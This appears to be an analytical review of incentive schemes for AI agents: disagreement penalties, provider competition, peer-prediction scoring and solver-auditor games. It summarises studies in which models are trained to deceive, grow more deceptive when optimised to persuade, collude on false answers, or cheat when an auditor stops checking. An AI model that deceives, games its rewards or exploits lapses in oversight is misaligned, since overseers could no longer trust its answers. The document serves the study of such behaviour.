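The general version applies the fixed charge for a known bias, but uses a bias inferred from the gap. For any gap D, let β₁ and β₂ be the pair of biases on the known curve for which β₂ − β₁ = D/η. Only one such pair exists, because f(b₁) − b₁ always falls as b₁ rises.

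Both rewards are 0 when D = 0. As D increases, agent 1's reward changes at the rate 2β₁ + D and agent 2's at the rate −2β₂ + D. Raising agent 1's action decreases D, so agent 1's reward falls at the rate 2β₁ + D. Raising agent 2's action increases D, so agent 2's reward falls at the rate 2β₂ − D. Apart from the D terms, these are the penalties that would cancel biases of β₁ and β₂.

Each agent stops where no small change would help it, which gives

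a₁ − θ = b₁ − β₁ − D/2

a₂ − θ = b₂ − β₂ + D/2.

Subtracting the upper line from the lower one cancels D and leaves β₂ − β₁ = b₂ − b₁, so the inferred biases are as far apart as the true ones. Both pairs lie on the curve, and only one pair on the curve has that difference, so the inferred biases equal the true biases. The biases then cancel in the two equations, leaving actions of θ − D/2 and θ + D/2, where D = η(b₂ − b₁). The designer's loss is η²(b₂ − b₁)²/2, and the designer can make it as small as desired by lowering η.

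Bergemann and colleagues also show that each agent's payoff has a single peak, whatever the other agent does. The solution is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. The agents act once, at the same time, under a schedule the designer fixed beforehand, so there is no separate stage for estimating and correcting the biases.

However, the schedule has to match the curve. Suppose agent 2's bias is always −2 times agent 1's, and the biases are +1 and −2. Without a reward, the loss is 5. The correct schedule at η = 0.1 penalises agent 2 about twice as steeply as agent 1 and reduces the loss to 0.045. If the designer instead gives both agents a penalty of 4.5D², the penalty still brings their actions together, but around the wrong action, θ − 0.5, and the loss is 0.545.

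### When the agents share a bias

If both agents have a bias of +1, both choose θ + 1. D is 0, so neither agent receives a penalty, and the loss stays at 2.

More generally, write m for the average of the two biases. Without any reward, the designer's loss is

2m² + (b₂ − b₁)²/2.

The equal penalty multiplies the last term by η² and does not change 2m², so it removes only the part of the bias that the agents do not share.

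The designer also can't tell from the size of the gap how large the loss is. Agents with biases of +3 and +1 would choose θ + 2.1 and θ + 1.9. These actions are 0.2 apart, as they are for the agents with biases of +1 and −1, but the loss is 8.02 instead of 0.02.

How much this matters depends on how often the agents' biases coincide. If each agent's bias averages zero, the two biases have equal variance, and their correlation is ρ, even a very steep penalty leaves a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of the expected loss. That fraction is zero when the biases are exactly opposite (ρ = −1), half when they are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), and 90% when ρ = 0.8.

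For language models trained on similar data, ρ is probably positive. The most direct evidence comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), which estimated how much various models value different outcomes. Larger models had more similar values, even across model families. The paper hypothesizes that shared pre-training data is a cause.

If that is right, a developer can't count on later training to make its model's biases differ from those of rivals' models. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that a model with only pre-training already favoured a few outputs. Training it to follow instructions exposed and strengthened this tendency but introduced no new patterns. The training experiments used one fairly small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and did not examine the pre-training data.

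Models' factual mistakes overlap as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, but the paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

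Pairing models from different families helps only a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. Yet pairs from different families both accepted 8.9% of the false claims, against 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. If biases were correlated as strongly as these errors, a steep penalty on disagreement would leave 68% of the loss within a family and 63% across families. This is only a rough guide, because mistakes about facts are not the same as preferences.

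A designer can still combine a fixed charge with the penalty on disagreement. The charge removes the average bias, if the designer knows it, and the penalty removes most of the bias that the agents don't share. Any shared bias that the designer failed to predict remains. The designer could also try to create opposite biases, for instance by training one agent to be too cautious and the other too bold, but both would keep any bias they inherited from the same base model.

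Knowing how the two biases are related is not enough if they rise together. If agent 2's bias is always twice agent 1's, the difference between them still determines both. But the same method would now reward agent 1 more and more for moving away from agent 2, and with a small η there would be no equilibrium.

Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may not lie on any curve, in which case their schedule cannot guarantee the ideal result. They leave open how best to link the rewards in that case, and whether the idea extends to more complicated settings than two agents who both know θ and each choose one number. Knowledge Problem's *what transactive energy already knows*, an economist's commentary on the paper, adds that the designer has to build the link between the agents by hand, whereas in a market such a link can emerge from prices.

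### Competition between AI providers

Users also link AI providers by choosing between them. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when this can protect a user even if every provider's model is misaligned.

In the simplest version of their model, each provider commits to a model that advises the user. The user works out how useful each model would be, picks the best one, and then acts on its advice. Each provider cares about what the user does, and gains nothing merely from being chosen. The result depends on one condition, which they call market alignment. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of action a when the facts are y, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to provider i. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

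w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c

is within ε of u(a, y) for every action and every set of facts. In other words, some mixture of the providers' aims has to come close to the user's aims.

One example is a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get well but also favours its own drug. If every treatment on offer belongs to one of the companies, these preferences cancel in the average, and the condition holds exactly. Suppose instead that every company values any prescription at 0.2 more than it is worth to the patient, and the doctor may also prescribe nothing. Every mixture of the companies' preferences then overvalues prescribing by the same 0.2. The best constant splits this error evenly between prescribing and not prescribing, which leaves ε = 0.1 however many companies join the market.

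When the condition holds, the user does at most 2ε worse in any Nash equilibrium than with a perfectly aligned model. If the user did worse than that, any provider could win the user over by offering the model that a perfectly aligned provider would offer. In equilibrium no provider wants to do this, so each must like the current outcome at least as much as the one that is best for the user. The current outcome must then also score at least as high as that one under any mixture of the providers' aims. One such mixture matches the user's aims to within ε, so the current outcome can be at most 2ε worse for the user.

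The same reasoning applies if the user hands over the task itself. Suppose one provider wants the action θ + 1, another wants θ − 1, and the user hires whichever comes closest to θ. If the first offers θ + 0.5, the second can win by offering θ − 0.4, a result it also prefers. The first can then offer θ + 0.3, and so on until they reach θ. If both want θ + 1, neither has a reason to offer anything closer to θ, so the user gets an action with their shared bias.

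This works only if the providers respond to each other. Collina and colleagues show why with the example of a judge who gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor's payoffs come only from convictions and the defence lawyer's only from acquittals. Together they add up to the judge's payoffs, so the condition holds exactly. If each lawyer advises the judge as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer describes all innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent. The judge then averages 5/3. When the lawyers take each other into account, the judge gets 2.

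### Evidence for the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures of models come closer to a user's aims than the best single model. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini scored 1,000 moral scenarios under a prompt that stood in for the user, then scored them again under 100 rewordings of that prompt. The best weighted mixture of the rewordings had about 52% less squared error than the best single rewording. When the target was real viewers' average film ratings, the reduction was 71% to 75%. Weighted mixtures also came closer to individual Americans' survey answers than any of nine language models.

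These tests show that mixing can help, but they measure average error, while the theorem requires a limit that holds for every action and every set of facts. The moral test also used the same model, with different prompts, as both the user and the providers. Collina and colleagues separately computed equilibria for small, mostly invented markets with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and in most cases did significantly better with two providers than with one.

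They also give a reason to expect the condition to hold in large markets. If each model's aims equal the user's plus an independent error that averages zero, the errors cancel as the number of models grows. For ten actions, ten possible sets of facts and ε = 0.1, their formula guarantees the condition with 95% probability once there are 415 models. However, the evidence of shared errors counts against the independence assumption, and adding more models doesn't cancel an error they all share.

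### Many users

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to users who want different things. The result depends on whether providers can offer each user a different model. If they can, a similar condition protects every user, because a provider can compete for one user without changing what the others see. The benchmark here is an aligned provider that has only the information all the providers share. The guarantee also holds when a new user with unusual aims arrives.

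If each provider must offer everyone the same model, the market can fail completely. Suppose provider 1 gets 1/3 when user 1 acts on correct information and 2/3 when user 2 does nothing, and provider 2's payoffs are the same with the users swapped. The users act only if someone informs them. A single public model informs both users or neither, so a provider gets 1/3 by informing them and 2/3 by revealing nothing. Both providers therefore reveal nothing, and neither user can do better by switching providers.

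A stronger condition can rule this out when providers can reveal everything they know. It requires each provider's aims to be close to a mixture of the users' aims, and every user to have some weight in at least one provider's mixture. In the survey data, the error for this condition was 30% to 40% larger than for the weaker one. The models also fitted some groups worse than others, and very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest political group to fit.

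### How competition differs from setting rewards

Competition requires less knowledge of the providers' biases than linked rewards do. With the squared losses used earlier, any two biases of opposite sign meet Collina and colleagues' condition exactly. For biases of +1 and −2, weighting the providers' losses by 2/3 and 1/3 gives the user's loss plus a constant. Nobody has to know these weights, whereas a designer who sets rewards from the difference between actions must know the exact curve.

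However, competition requires much more of the user. In Collina and colleagues' analysis, the user must judge correctly how good each model's help will be, which they list among its limitations, whereas the designer in Bergemann and colleagues' scheme only has to measure the gap between two actions. The providers must also commit to their models in advance, which fits models with fixed weights better than agents that keep changing.

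Real providers usually gain from being chosen. That could push them to serve users better even when they share a bias, but it also rewards them for misleading users about quality. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

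## Scoring an agent's answer against other agents' answers

A penalty on disagreement suits tasks in which each agent chooses a number, such as gigabytes of memory. Agents also answer questions in words, and sometimes the designer cannot check those answers. For example, a hospital might ask several models about the safety of a rare drug combination that no trial has tested. In such cases, peer prediction scores each answer by how well it helps predict other agents' answers.

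### Proper scoring rules

The idea comes from methods of rewarding forecasters. A *scoring rule* bases a forecaster's reward on the probabilities it stated and what then happened. The rule is *proper* if the forecaster gets the highest expected reward by stating its true beliefs, and *strictly proper* if every other statement gives a lower expected reward.

Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance. If its score is the probability it stated for whatever happens, stating 70% scores an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but stating 100% scores 0.7. That rule isn't proper, because it rewards exaggeration. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the logarithm of the same probability. Stating q then scores 0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q) on average, which is highest at q = 0.7. Under the quadratic rule, the score is twice the probability stated for the event that happened, minus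 the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. Misstating its beliefs then lowers the forecaster's average score by the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities it believes and those it states.

Both rules need an event to score against. In 2005 Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed scoring against another agent's report instead. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models in economic theory, explains that honesty can then be an equilibrium even if nobody learns the truth. This works only if an agent's private information is related to the other agent's report. Otherwise a constant answer does at least as well as an honest one.

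For example, two agents might answer a yes-or-no question for which both answers are equally likely, each independently finding the right answer 80% of the time. Before either agent answers, the second has a 50% chance of saying yes. If the first says yes, that chance rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. The first agent's score is the change its answer makes in the log probability of the second agent's answer. Agreement earns log(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 and disagreement earns log(0.32/0.5) = −0.45. An honest agent averages 0.07, one that guesses at random averages −0.07, and one that always says the opposite of what it believes averages −0.21.

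### Source, target and expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted this score to language models, whose answers may run to hundreds of words. The *source* is the agent whose answer is under evaluation, the *target* is another agent that answered the same question, and the *expert* is a model that predicts the target's answer. The source's score is

log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

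To get the first term, the program shows the expert three earlier questions with both agents' answers, then the new question and the source's answer. It records the probability the expert assigns to the target's exact answer. For the second term, it repeats this without any of the source's answers. Each participant takes a turn as source with each target and each expert, and the program ranks the answers by their totals.

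In the paper's illustration, three participants answer a question about the law of evidence, and one, Eve, is deceptive. Eve's answer lowers the log-probability of another participant's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, so it scores −16.4 for that effect. Eve's total is −16.7, and the other two participants' totals are 34.9 and 33.8.

This method differs from a vote because a good answer can help the expert foresee other agents' mistakes. In slides for a talk on it, Qiu and colleagues use a puzzle from a 1982 college admissions test, which asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The obvious answer is 3, but the correct one is 4, which the test's setters missed. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can guess that others will say 3, but someone who believes it is 3 has no reason to expect anyone to say 4.

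Participants earn nothing when they serve as targets, but they don't know which role they are playing, so they have no reason to answer differently. The expert can also earn the sum of the two log-probabilities as a reward. Because the logarithmic rule is proper, the expert does best by reporting the probabilities it actually believes. Qiu and colleagues left this reward out of their experiments on the grounds that weak models tend not to deceive.

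### When honesty is an equilibrium

The first theorem assumes a *shared prior*, meaning that all participants and experts agree beforehand on how likely each combination of answers is. The designer doesn't need to know these probabilities. Under this assumption, honest answers and honest predictions form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each agent maximises its expected reward given what it privately knows. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected reward.

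The proof first shows that if one source lies while the expert takes its answer as honest, the expert's predictions move away from the true probabilities, which lowers the source's average score under the logarithmic rule. The second step compares the honest equilibrium with others. An honest source's expected score is the *mutual information* between its answer and the target's, a measure of how much one answer reduces uncertainty about the other. In the yes-or-no example it is 0.07. Distorting either answer can reduce mutual information but never increase it.

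Honesty may not be the only equilibrium with the highest payoff. If both agents always say the opposite of what they believe, and the expert knows this, each still averages 0.07. If everyone always says yes, the expert can predict the targets without help, so every source scores 0. This is worse for the participants, but no agent can raise its score by becoming honest alone, because the others' answers are still fully predictable.

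The proof that honesty maximizes reward applies only to participants. An expert's reward is a sum of logarithms of probabilities, so it can't exceed 0, and it reaches 0 when every answer is certain in advance. Experts trained on this reward therefore do best when the participants reveal nothing.

The second theorem replaces the shared prior with the assumption that each agent's prior is drawn independently from one population. It also limits how far two priors can differ and how strongly one answer can bear on another. If the pool of participants and experts is large enough, then with high probability no participant can gain more than a small amount ε, on average, by lying. The required pool grows slightly faster than 1/ε², so halving ε requires a little more than four times as many agents.

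"Honest" here means that an agent gives the answer it believes. Neither theorem guarantees that the belief is true.

### Tests on language models

Qiu and colleagues gathered 37,079 questions in 85 domains and used the known answers only to measure accuracy. In the main training test, they first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer deceptively. Its accuracy fell from 50.80% to 43.10% after 2,000 steps, 37.45% after 5,000 and 34.24% after 7,000. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train each of these three versions to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score. After 6,400 steps of this second training, accuracy rose to 47.70%, 44.08% and 43.23%, recovering 60%, 50% and 54% of the loss.

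The expert that produced those scores had only 135 million parameters and no special training. Qiu and colleagues also tried replacing its scores with those of a judge, a model that rates each answer from 1 to 10. Neither a judge of the same size nor one with 7 billion parameters restored as much accuracy as the expert did.

Another test compared how well the two methods tell honest answers from deceptive ones. The participants in each trial were copies of one model with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, some told to answer honestly and others to deceive convincingly. Judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the participants were over 100 times the size of the expert.

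Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror who hears an informant. A juror who can work out the case alone gains little from the testimony, so an honest informant and a lying one have similar effects. A lie does much more damage to the predictions of a juror who has to rely on the informant.

Qiu and colleagues' detailed results are less uniform. In one comparison, models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters answered questions, and the researchers correlated each method's scores with whether the answers were right.

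| Parameters of the expert or judge | 0.135bn | 0.36bn | 0.5bn | 1bn | 3bn | 7bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Model as judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues note that even a good score tends to have a low correlation with a right-or-wrong label. Still, the largest judge did better than any of the peer-prediction experts, and the largest expert scored wrong answers higher than right ones on average. A designer with a capable, trusted judge may therefore do better to use it.

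A small expert wasn't always better at detecting deception either. In another test, the honest version of a model outscored the deceptive version on an average of 74% of questions when the expert was Qwen2.5-7B, and on 70% when the expert had only 0.36 billion parameters. With Mistral-7B, which is about as large as Qwen2.5-7B, it did so on 62%. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by trying several on questions with known answers, so in practice the method still needs some ground truth.

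They also scored Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using Mistral-7B as the expert, and the larger models tended to score higher. Across domains, the correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.50. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

To test whether the method just rewards answers that resemble the majority's, Qiu and colleagues ran trials with three honest and three deceptive participants from different model families, and peer prediction again did better with weaker experts. The same was true against a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. But in a group of four copies of one 8-billion-parameter model, with Mistral-7B as the expert, deceptive answers scored higher once at least half of the group was deceptive. With the 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored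 higher when two of the four were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. The theorems consider only one agent lying at a time, so they don't cover agents that agree on a false answer in advance.

### From answers to actions

Bergemann and colleagues use such scores to control what agents do as well as what they report. Each agent reports its *type*, which covers what it wants, what it can do and what it believes about the other agents. The designer knows which beliefs go with each type, so a reported type also serves as a forecast of the other agents' reports. The designer scores that forecast with the quadratic rule, multiplies the score by a large number Λ (lambda), and tells each agent how to act.

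The reward also subtracts what an agent of the reported type would gain from the instructed actions. For an honest agent, this exactly cancels its own preferences, leaving only the score. If any agent departs from its instructions, the reward is minus infinity.

An agent may gain by lying about its type, because the subtraction then no longer matches what it really wants. Let M be the most it could gain this way. Lying also lowers its expected score by Λ times the sum of squared gaps between its true beliefs and those of the type it claims to be. If δ is the smallest such sum for any two types, the agent does best by being honest whenever Λ is at least M/δ. Proposition 7 in the paper states that the designer can make any set of instructions the agents are able to follow into an equilibrium if there are at least two agents and finitely many types, and no two types of an agent hold the same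 beliefs about the others.

The paper's example has two agents, which can be pictured as security monitors watching a server that is under attack with probability 1/2. During an attack, both see suspicious traffic (type H). When there is no attack, one of them, chosen at random, sees suspicious traffic and the other sees normal traffic (type L). The designer wants both agents to cut the connection during an attack and neither to cut it otherwise, but each agent prefers to cut it whether or not there is an attack.

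A monitor of type H thinks the other is also H with probability 2/3, because H comes from an attack with probability 1/2 and from a false alarm with probability 1/4. A monitor of type L knows that the other is H. Reporting H therefore amounts to a forecast of 2/3 and 1/3, and reporting L to a forecast of 1 and 0. The quadratic rule gives these scores, before multiplying by Λ:

| Own report | The other reports H | The other reports L |
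|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If the other monitor is honest, type H expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from reporting H and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 from reporting L. Type L gets 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Both types therefore score 2/9 more by reporting honestly. The designer tells both monitors to cut the connection only when both report H, which happens exactly when there is an attack. Both types value cutting the connection equally, so lying can't gain them anything beyond the score, and any positive Λ is enough.

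In another equilibrium, one monitor always reports H and the other always reports L. The monitor reporting L averages a score of 1 and would get 7/9 by switching to H, while the monitor reporting H gets 1/9 and would get −1 by switching to L. The reports now carry no information, the monitors never cut the connection, and the designer gets the right result only half the time. The monitor reporting L does better than if both were honest, when it would average 2/3. Bergemann and colleagues leave excluding unwanted equilibria to future work.

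### Unlimited rewards and known beliefs

Proposition 7 assumes that rewards cost the designer nothing and have no upper limit. Λ must be larger when the types' beliefs are more similar. If two types differ by d in the probability they give to the other agent's being H, an agent of either type expects to score 2d²Λ more by reporting honestly than by posing as the other type. If lying would otherwise gain the agent 1, Λ must be at least 4.5 for d = 1/3, as in the example, and at least 5,000 for d = 0.01. If the designer can't raise Λ above 100, the guarantee fails for types whose beliefs differ by less than about 7 percentage points.

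A larger Λ may not help an agent that has to learn from experience. In the example, the reward for a monitor that reports H varies by 2Λ/3 depending on the other's report, while honesty gains it 2Λ/9. Raising Λ increases both by the same factor, so the benefit of honesty is no easier to detect. If the training method also rescales rewards, a large Λ shrinks the part of the reward that cancels the agent's own preferences relative to the rest. Training programs also can't use a reward of minus infinity, so the designer would have to substitute a large finite penalty, which would apply to both agents whenever either made a mistake.

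The designer must also know what each type believes about the others, which is a demanding requirement when the model's preferences are uncertain. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by having the expert supply the probabilities, but their first theorem then needs a shared prior, which Bergemann and colleagues do not need. In general, Proposition 7's rewards may also depend on the true state of the world, so the designer may need to observe it before giving them, although in the example the honest reports reveal it.

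If two types of agent hold the same beliefs about their peers' reports, no reward based on those reports can separate them, however large it is. This happens when an agent can't infer anything about the other agents from its own preferences. For example, a model that wants to cut every connection and one that doesn't may expect exactly the same reports from their peers. Shared bias, which defeats a penalty on disagreement, could help here, because a model that knows its own bias would have reason to expect the same bias in others.

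Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark and compare it to a 1988 theorem by Crémer and McLean about auctions. They suggest that their result may motivate mechanisms that depend less on the fine details of agents' beliefs.

### Errors that models share

In the yes-or-no example, suppose all the other agents believe the same falsehood. An agent that repeats it earns 0.31 for each of them, and one that tells the truth earns −0.45. An agent that knows the others are wrong therefore gains by lying. The first theorem doesn't rule this out, because it treats an agent's own answer as everything the agent privately knows. Longer answers can reduce the problem. For example, "It is 4, though most people say 3" is true and also helps an expert predict a 3.

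An agent earns no reward for information that only it has, because that information doesn't help to predict other agents' answers. Qiu and colleagues propose using a large and varied pool of agents, so that no agent can be sure it is the only one that knows something. In the talk they call this a heuristic and say they aren't satisfied with it.

Variety may be hard to find among language models. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) collected 25 answers per question from each of five open models and combined them with five voting rules. No rule was consistently more accurate than a single answer. When several models got a problem from the MATH benchmark wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The models were also better at predicting what other models would say than at identifying what was true. Shared facts can't be the only cause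 of this agreement, because some pairs of models made choices with a correlation of up to 0.35 even when the question was a random string of characters with four arbitrary options. The study tested voting rules and not Qiu and colleagues' score, so its results don't contradict the training experiment, but they suggest that a pool of honest models can agree on something false.

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested a related method in which each voter also predicts how the others will vote. On 871 code-review items and four models, every version was about one percentage point less accurate than a simple majority vote. But the method reduced the average gap between the models' combined confidence and accuracy by 21% to 32%.

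Some newer schemes still depend on agreement. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train several models together with their combined answer as the target, so a mistake they all make becomes part of the target. In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, Jiang (2026) scores the sources that an AI summary draws on and removes unreliable ones, which made the summaries more accurate. Outside sources may have less in common than models trained on similar data.

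Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, points out that agreement between peers also understates how much an answer reveals about the question. In the yes-or-no example, the mutual information is 0.07 between the two agents' answers but 0.19 between one agent's answer and the truth. Robertson's alternative needs only one model, which the designer runs twice on the same question. If the answers differ, the model gets −1. If they match, the designer runs the model on new questions until it gives that answer again, and the reward is the number of these extra runs minus one. A model that is right 80% of the time averages 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, while one that guesses at random or always says yes averages 0. But a model that is wrong 80% of the time also averages 0.36, because the method rewards answers that depend on the question, whether or not they are true.

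Occasional checks against the truth can separate those two models. Gao's *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* studies a rule under which a trusted evaluator checks an agent's report with some probability and rewards the agent if they agree. If the report isn't checked, the agent gets a fixed reward. This rule gives stronger guarantees than a large set of peer-prediction mechanisms and needs fewer checks. Suppose the evaluator checks one answer in twenty, and honest answers pass 80% of the time and false ones 20%. With a reward of 20 for each pass, an honest answer earns 0.6 more on average than a false one, whatever the other agents say. The agent must not be able to tell which answers the evaluator will check, and the evaluator must be able to judge at least a few questions of the same kind.

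## Rewarding one agent for finding another's errors

A trusted evaluator can check only a few answers. To cover the rest, a designer can reward an auditor for finding errors in another agent's work. The audited agent's incentive to be careful then depends on how often the auditor checks its work, which depends on the auditor's rewards.

### Becker's offender

The idea comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated offenders as people who weigh costs and benefits like anyone else. In his model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. If the offence is worth Y, the chance of conviction is p and the punishment is equivalent to losing f, the expected utility is

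p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y),

where U is the value the person puts on each amount.

For someone indifferent to risk, this is Y − pf, so a 1% chance of a 10,000 fine deters as well as a 10% chance of a 1,000 fine. The first option costs society less, because catching people requires police and courts, while a fine only transfers money. So if offenders are indifferent to risk, or dislike it, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those severely. If they like risk, the chance of conviction deters them more than the size of the punishment does. Becker thought the crime statistics of his time fit this last case.

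Becker let society choose p, the chance of detection. In practice, an inspector with their own costs often decides how hard to look. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, modeled the police as a second player and found that, under a wide variety of conditions, a heavier penalty only reduces enforcement and doesn't change the equilibrium crime rate. As Spengler explains, Becker's result holds only if the chance of detection doesn't respond to what offenders do.

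### The solver and the auditor

Agarwal and colleagues apply this game to AI agents. A *solver* either answers a question honestly or passes off a poor answer as a good one, for instance by presenting a guess with full confidence. The auditor then decides whether to audit the answer, which means sending it to a slower procedure, such as human review, that settles the matter.

The solver receives r_A if its answer goes unaudited or passes the audit, and a lower reward, r_M, if the audit exposes it as dishonest. A dishonest solver also gains Ω, because earlier training may have favoured answers that merely sound right. The auditor receives r_catch for exposing a dishonest answer, loses r_fp for auditing an honest one, and loses a further r_audit for every audit.

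Let h be the share of answers that are honest and q the share that the auditor checks. By being dishonest, the solver gains Ω and loses q(r_A − r_M) on average, so it has no preference either way when

q = Ω/(r_A − r_M).

An audit earns the auditor (1 − h)r_catch − h·r_fp − r_audit on average, which is zero when

h = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp).

Suppose r_catch is 1, r_audit is 0.2, r_fp is 0.6, Ω is 1 and the penalty gap r_A − r_M is 4. Then h = 0.8/1.6 = 50% and q = 1/4 = 25%. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the solver is always honest, the auditor does best to stop auditing. The solver then gains by cheating, so auditing becomes worthwhile, and that makes honesty worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is *mixed*, meaning that each agent randomises at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

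Doubling the penalty gap to 8 halves the audits and leaves honesty at 50%, so more dishonest answers go undetected. The solver's honesty depends only on the auditor's rewards, as the other rows of the table show.

| Rewards | Honest answers | Audits | Dishonest answers that escape, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Penalty gap of 8 instead of 4 | 50% | 12.5% | 43.75% |
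| Reward of 5 for a catch instead of 1 | 86% | 25% | 11% |
| Cost of 1.4 for a false alarm instead of 0.6 | 33% | 25% | 50% |

Ω doesn't appear in the formula for h either, so a stronger temptation leads to more audits but no more dishonesty. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) treats this as part of the same paradox and argues that it disappears in finite populations.

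Tsebelis concluded that governments should change the payoffs of the police. Even this can backfire in some versions of the game. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2004 paper by Andreozzi titled *Rewarding policemen increases crime*.

People don't follow the formula exactly. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, and Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the theory with laboratory experiments. Heavier punishment reduced inspections in such experiments, but it also deterred offenders more than the equilibrium predicts. Rauhut and Junker attribute the deterrence to limits in people's strategic reasoning. Language models in training may also depart from the equilibrium, since they respond to the rewards they have received and don't necessarily anticipate what the other agent will do.

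### Why not just raise both rewards?

The designer doesn't have to pay for training rewards, so the problem seems easy to solve. By choosing the rewards, the designer can put the equilibrium anywhere. For example, with a reward of 100 for a catch and a penalty gap of 100, the formulas give 99% honesty with audits of only 1% of answers.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that the agents may never settle at the mixed equilibrium, because neither loses anything by drifting away from its equilibrium rate. If honesty rises a little above that rate, the auditor learns to audit less. The solver then learns to cheat more, the auditor learns to audit more again, and the cycle can repeat.

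This problem is worse when the auditor rarely catches a dishonest answer. In the example with rewards of 100, that would happen about once in 12,600 answers, so the agents would almost never experience the rewards that are supposed to keep them honest and watchful.

The designer would most like the solver to be honest without any audits. This isn't an equilibrium, because a solver that nobody audits gains Ω by cheating. But models change their behaviour gradually over many training steps, so Agarwal and colleagues try to keep the agents near the desired outcome by changing the rewards during training.

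They do this with a *bandit algorithm*, which chooses repeatedly among options of unknown value, in this case eight reward schedules. One rewards the auditor more for catching errors, another penalizes it more for false alarms, and two others reward the solver more for declining to answer. After each round of training, the algorithm measures how good the results are for the designer and updates its average for the schedule it used, giving recent rounds more weight. It then draws a random score for each schedule, centred on that schedule's average, and uses the schedule with the highest score next. Scores vary more for schedules it has seldom used lately, so it keeps returning to them.

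### The programming experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. The solver writes a Python program or abstains. The auditor reads the program and either writes one test that it predicts the program will fail or abstains. Separate tests establish whether the program is correct. The designer values a wrong program at 0.5 if the auditor catches it and −1 if it doesn't, and an abstention at 0.1.

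The main measure was the *hallucination rate*, the share of all samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program instead of abstaining. With the bandit algorithm, it fell from 0.619 to 0.286 over 80 rounds. Three other training runs ended close to where they began:

| Training | Final hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Rewards adjusted by the bandit algorithm | 0.286 |
| One of the eight schedules, kept fixed (the "default") | 0.598 |
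| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 0.608 |
| Solver alone, with no auditor | 0.622 |

The default schedule failed because the auditor could avoid any penalty by abstaining. It gives the auditor 1 for a catch, −1 for a false alarm and −2 for an invalid test, while abstaining earns 0.05 if the program is correct and 0 if it is wrong. By round 46, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time.

That removed the solver's reason to abstain. Under the same schedule, the solver earns 1 for a correct program, −1 for a wrong one that the auditor catches, and 0.1 for either abstaining or submitting a wrong program that the auditor misses. If the auditor caught half of all wrong programs, the solver would do better to abstain whenever its chance of being right was below 38%. If the auditor is silent, the solver should always guess, because a wrong program earns as much as abstaining.

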